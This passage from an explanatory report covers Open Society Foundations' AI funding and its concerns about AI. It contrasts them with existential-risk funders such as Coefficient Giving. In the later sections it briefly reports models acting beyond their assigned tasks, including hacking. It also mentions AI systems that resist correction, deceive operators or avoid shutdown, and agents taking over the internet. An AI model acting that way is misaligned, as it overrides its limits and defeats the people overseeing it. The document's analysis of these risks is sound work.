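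The members adopted five aims. They wanted AI to protect democracy and people's rights, and innovation to serve the public interest. They would also support workers as AI changed their jobs, press AI companies to be more transparent and accountable, and help develop international rules. OSF used the launch to set out its own concerns about AI's harms.

The members promised to align their investments with the five aims, according to Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*. Each foundation stayed in charge of its own money, with no common budget or joint committee to choose grantees. A Ford spokesperson told Devex that the group hoped to add members, and that Ford wanted to persuade other funders to give more multiyear general support.

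The $200 million associated with the coalition was almost certainly money the ten foundations had already invested. OSF's release said that they "collectively have $200 million invested in this field" and described the coalition as building on years of work. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) opened by reporting that the coalition "will invest at least $200 million", as if this were a new pledge, but later explained that the foundations had invested that amount so far and had not said how much more they would give.

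Neither OSF nor Devex gave OSF's share of the $200 million. Dividing the total equally among the ten members would be misleading because they differ greatly in size and in how long they have funded technology work. The release also set no target for new spending, so there is no baseline for judging whether the coalition led to grants its members would not have made anyway.

Some of the same foundations later pooled money in Humanity AI, an American fund with ten members. Six came from the 2023 coalition: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. OSF is not a member, and neither are Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons or the Wallace Global Fund.

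## What dangers do they see in AI, and how do they differ from existential-risk funders?

When OSF joined the 2023 coalition, Laleh Ispahani, who then ran its American programs, argued that failing to regulate new technology can cause harms ranging from threats to children's safety to the erosion of democracy, and that AI could do more damage than social media had. In OSF's announcement, she cited racially based "risk scoring" tools that needlessly keep people in prison and deepfake videos that weaken trust in democracy. She also expected economic upheaval and job losses.

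Courts and parole boards in the United States use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Software that learns from arrest records can give higher scores to people from heavily policed neighborhoods, even if they are no more likely to reoffend. The person harmed is identifiable and can in principle learn of the score and challenge it. Human rights lawyers already know how to handle such cases, which may be why Ispahani began there.

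OSF has also funded work on who owns the technology, including fellowships on market concentration in 2024. The European AI and Society Fund's *Global Fellowship Program on AI & Market Power* (2024) invited researchers to study the business models behind large AI systems and the "so-called partnerships" between companies that supply one another. A large cloud company can use such a deal to gain influence over an AI developer without buying it.

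The same year, OSF published an interview about its support for journalists who investigate AI, which its grantee the Pulitzer Center reprinted as *Q&A With Open Society Foundations* (2024). The introduction calls AI one of the greatest opportunities for innovation in the media and also the greatest threat to it. Autocrats use the technology to watch and suppress people, but reporters can use it to expose the autocrats.

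OSF's president, Binaifer Nowrojee, has recently become more explicit about AI. Speaking at Berkeley in October 2025, she described governments tracking human rights defenders and hacking their devices, but did not mention AI by name (Nowrojee, 2025, *Human Rights Protections and Accountability in a Changing World*). Eight months later, she devoted a substantial part of a lecture in Vienna to AI. She argued that companies are building it in a way that concentrates "extraordinary power and wealth in the hands of a few men" (Nowrojee, 2026, *Reimagining Human Rights for an Uncertain World*). She said these companies have turned humanity's shared writing, art and science into private property, and that they rely on poorly paid workers and on communities whose water and energy they consume.

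She warned that if this concentration continues, AI could also help states watch and control people, leave workers without a livelihood, and speed up war until there is no time for deliberation or law. As an example of the last risk, she described a US missile strike that killed schoolgirls in Minab, Iran, whose school had been an unverified target in a database. She linked the strike to AI but did not explain what part AI had played, so it is weak evidence for her point. She also saw benefits in AI, and OSF supports a project that uses chatbots to teach Afghan girls whom the Taliban have barred from school.

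### AI in the $300 million American initiative

AI has a much smaller place in the $300 million program for the United States that OSF announced in May 2026. The program has two parts. The first defends civil liberties and the rule of law, through lawsuits against government overreach and work to expose corruption. The second combines civil rights with economic aims such as living wages and affordable childcare, and it contains the announcement's only reference to AI, a promise of protection against "emerging forms of discrimination, including algorithmic bias".

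The $300 million covers five years. When Beaty reported on the launch, OSF had committed $20 million of it for 2026, to be spent on litigation, defending nonprofits and tracking corruption. Ispahani told Beaty that OSF would look for state policies that protect vulnerable groups and that other states could copy. A state law on biased hiring software would fit that description, but her examples were wages, childcare and housing. Counting the $300 million as AI funding would therefore be a serious error.

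In his statement at the launch, Alex Soros discussed economic well-being and rights but did not mention AI. He does not seem to have made a public argument about AI comparable to his father's.

### George Soros's own argument

George Soros has long argued that AI favors dictatorships. At Davos in January 2019, he warned that machine learning gives repressive governments "instruments of control" (Soros, *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, 2019). His main example was China's social credit system, which he expected to gather information about each person in a central database and use algorithms to judge whether that person threatened the one-party state. He acknowledged that the system was not yet fully operational.

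Soros gave two reasons why authoritarian governments have the advantage. Surveillance helps them stay in power, while in an open society the same tools threaten the freedoms the state is supposed to protect. Open societies also have to regulate the companies that make these tools, whereas an authoritarian government can declare them "national champions" and help them grow. He repeated the argument at Davos in 2022, naming Russia as well as China, according to Euronews' *George Soros blames AI and new tech for helping repressive regimes* (2022).

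By 2023 Soros was more alarmed about AI. *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?* (Soros, 2023) ranked it first among the causes of the world's troubles, ahead of climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to speak freely about AI, had struck him. Hinton thought machines might surpass human intelligence within five to 20 years and would soon learn that gaining power helped them reach their goals. Soros compared the situation to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop.

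This brings him close to the people who fear human extinction from AI. But the one thing he said "we can be sure of" was the political danger that AI helps closed societies and threatens open ones. He wanted regulation and thought it would have to apply worldwide, because anyone who evaded it would gain an advantage. But he thought such rules were unattainable because open and closed societies disagree about what to regulate and why.

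OSF has not adopted this pessimism. Soros published the essay under his own name, when his son already chaired the board. Five months later, OSF joined a coalition whose aims included international AI rules. In supporting journalists and Afghan students, OSF also assumes that people can use AI against repression. Soros's argument would be stronger if he had compared how much AI helps dictators with how much it helps their opponents.

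### Coefficient Giving and the fear of losing control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest donor whose AI grants aim mainly to prevent such a catastrophe. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It compares causes it might fund by how much is at stake, how little others are doing and how much a donor could achieve.

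Those who put AI high on that list argue that developers may build systems far more capable than people. If such a system had goals that conflicted with human ones, it might resist correction, and people might be unable to overpower it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), proponents conclude that extinction or subjugation would matter more than every other problem, and that prevention has to begin early because a superintelligent system would act too fast for anyone to respond.

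This concern became widely known in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause large experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* quotes both documents and traces similar warnings to 2014.

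Open Philanthropy's early AI grants went largely to researchers. According to the European AI Fund's *How to Fund Public Interest Work Around AI in Europe?*, the three largest items in the 2021 budget of Open Philanthropy's "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" program were its own fellowships for machine learning researchers and grants to two university centers, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown. The Georgetown center studies policy, so the program was not purely technical. By then, most other American foundations had shifted from funding research toward using its findings for social goals.

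OSF's known technology grantees are mostly advocacy groups that seek legal limits on how AI is used. Existential-risk funders put more money into alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Police could still use a well-aligned system to identify protesters, and banning facial recognition at protests would do little about a system that evades its developers' control.

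The two sides also mean different things by control. Nowrojee rejects the idea that technology's development is "beyond our control", and she wants to regulate AI and stop a powerful few from directing it for their own ends. Existential-risk funders worry that even well-meaning developers could lose control of an AI system.

The sums are hard to compare because OSF's AI spending is unknown. AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's total for AI safety research at $336 million. The ten foundations in the 2023 coalition, including OSF, together had $200 million invested in their field that November. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of work, but one existential-risk funder appears to have spent more on its side of the problem than several large foundations had on theirs. OSF's budget would allow it to spend far more on AI than it has in known grants.

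This comparison is based on what the two funders say and pay for. OSF has not announced the difference as a policy. Neither Ispahani's 2023 statement nor Nowrojee's Vienna lecture mentions human extinction or the donors who concentrate on it. OSF's grant records are incomplete, so they cannot prove that it has never supported a group concerned about extinction.

### Which danger deserves the money?

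People who prioritize present harms can point to a police identification system that a Greek regulator has ruled unlawful, and to companies already using AI in ways that affect people's jobs and privacy. They also argue that these harms come from a concentration of power that will get worse if nobody checks it. An Inter Press Service commentary from September 2025 described AI governance as a question of "power distribution and accountability" and warned that the companies were accumulating immense, largely unchecked power.

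Their argument about neglect is even stronger. Companies pay for most of AI's technical development but have little reason to fund a watchdog that will sue them or lobby for tighter laws. They have some reason to fund alignment, because customers want systems that follow instructions. According to AlgorithmWatch, OpenAI has offered grants for research on the alignment and safety of "superhuman AI systems" since 2023. If a foundation should fund what companies won't, it has a good case for choosing EDRi over another alignment project.

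Existential-risk funders can reply that companies also face pressure to release new models quickly, and may spend too little on safety even when their own survival is at stake. In September 2026 two former Anthropic safety researchers complained publicly that existential threats were receiving too little attention. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down. He said that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year.

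A forecast by the head of an AI company is not proof, but the concern is now based on more than thought experiments. Veiga reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had acted beyond the tasks they were given, and that Anthropic's cases included hacking. These incidents are far less serious than human extinction, but they show that developers cannot always keep current systems within the limits they set.

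The other main argument for putting extinction first is scale. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. If a research program cut that chance by a tenth, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation. On these assumptions, very few projects on present harms could match that.

Nobody can measure either number well. The chance of catastrophe might be much higher than one in a thousand or much lower, and a research program might reduce it only slightly or, by helping companies build more capable systems, increase it. A digital rights group can at least learn whether it won a case. This uncertainty doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, but it makes the calculation a poor guide to how a foundation should divide its budget.

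People who work on present harms can also argue that their work prepares governments for larger dangers. A regulator that can't get information about a police database is unlikely to manage to supervise a far more powerful system. But the Greek case took five years from complaint to ruling, and it ended well because the police had not fully deployed the system. If people lost control of a highly capable AI, they might be unable to correct the mistake. Both arguments seem right to medium-sized institutions that must choose between these problems, but neither determines how much to spend on each.

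### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics go further and argue that attention to extinction does damage. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with AI's dangers today. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google and the other two are academics in Montreal, so this argument does not come only from the industry's opponents. Other critics suspect that talk of extinction benefits companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from the companies' current behavior.

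Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

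This is good evidence that the public's supply of worry isn't fixed, but weaker evidence about foundations and parliaments, whose money and time are limited. A dollar that a foundation gives to alignment research cannot also pay for an EDRi lawyer. But it is diverted from digital rights only if the donor would otherwise have given it to that cause, and a donor like Coefficient Giving might well have spent it on global health instead.

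The history of the AI Act also gives the distraction argument little support. European negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, the same year the two public warnings appeared. It met some of the digital rights groups' demands and added safety duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Governments' wish to keep police and border powers explains the groups' losses better than fear of extinction does.

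### Where the two sides agree

Some groups that work on present harms also take long-term risks seriously. One is AlgorithmWatch, which has received money from the pooled fund that OSF helped found. Its *Position Paper* objects to the outsized attention that "superintelligence" and artificial general intelligence receive when existing models already urgently need governance. This disagreement with existential-risk funders is about priorities and leaves room for cooperation on particular rules.

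The 2023 coalition promised to improve the "interpretability" of AI models and the openness of the companies that make them. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its output. It could help a rejected job applicant show that a hiring system was biased, and existential-risk funders support it because it might reveal that a model is pursuing a hidden goal.

Both sides also have reasons to want outside audits, although they would want auditors to check for different things. A civil rights group might compare a system's error rates for Black and white defendants. Someone worried about losing control of AI would test whether a model deceives its operators or tries to avoid being shut down. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes a program that funds AI evaluation, auditing and accountability. MacArthur was one of OSF's partners in the 2023 coalition,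 and its program covers security and safety as well as human rights.

Legal liability could serve both aims too. If developers had to pay for the harm their systems cause, victims of discrimination could seek compensation, and companies would have a financial reason to prevent larger accidents. But liability works badly for extinction, because no court could award damages afterward. Existential-risk funders therefore have more reason to want tests and limits before a system is released.

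The Packard Foundation, another partner from 2023, has funded work closer to the existential-risk side. It gave $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries work on reducing AI's risks. Participants have warned in joint statements that a loss of human control could be catastrophic. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 under "Special Initiatives" and $150,000 in core support in 2026 under a heading that also covers its work on democracy, rights and governance.
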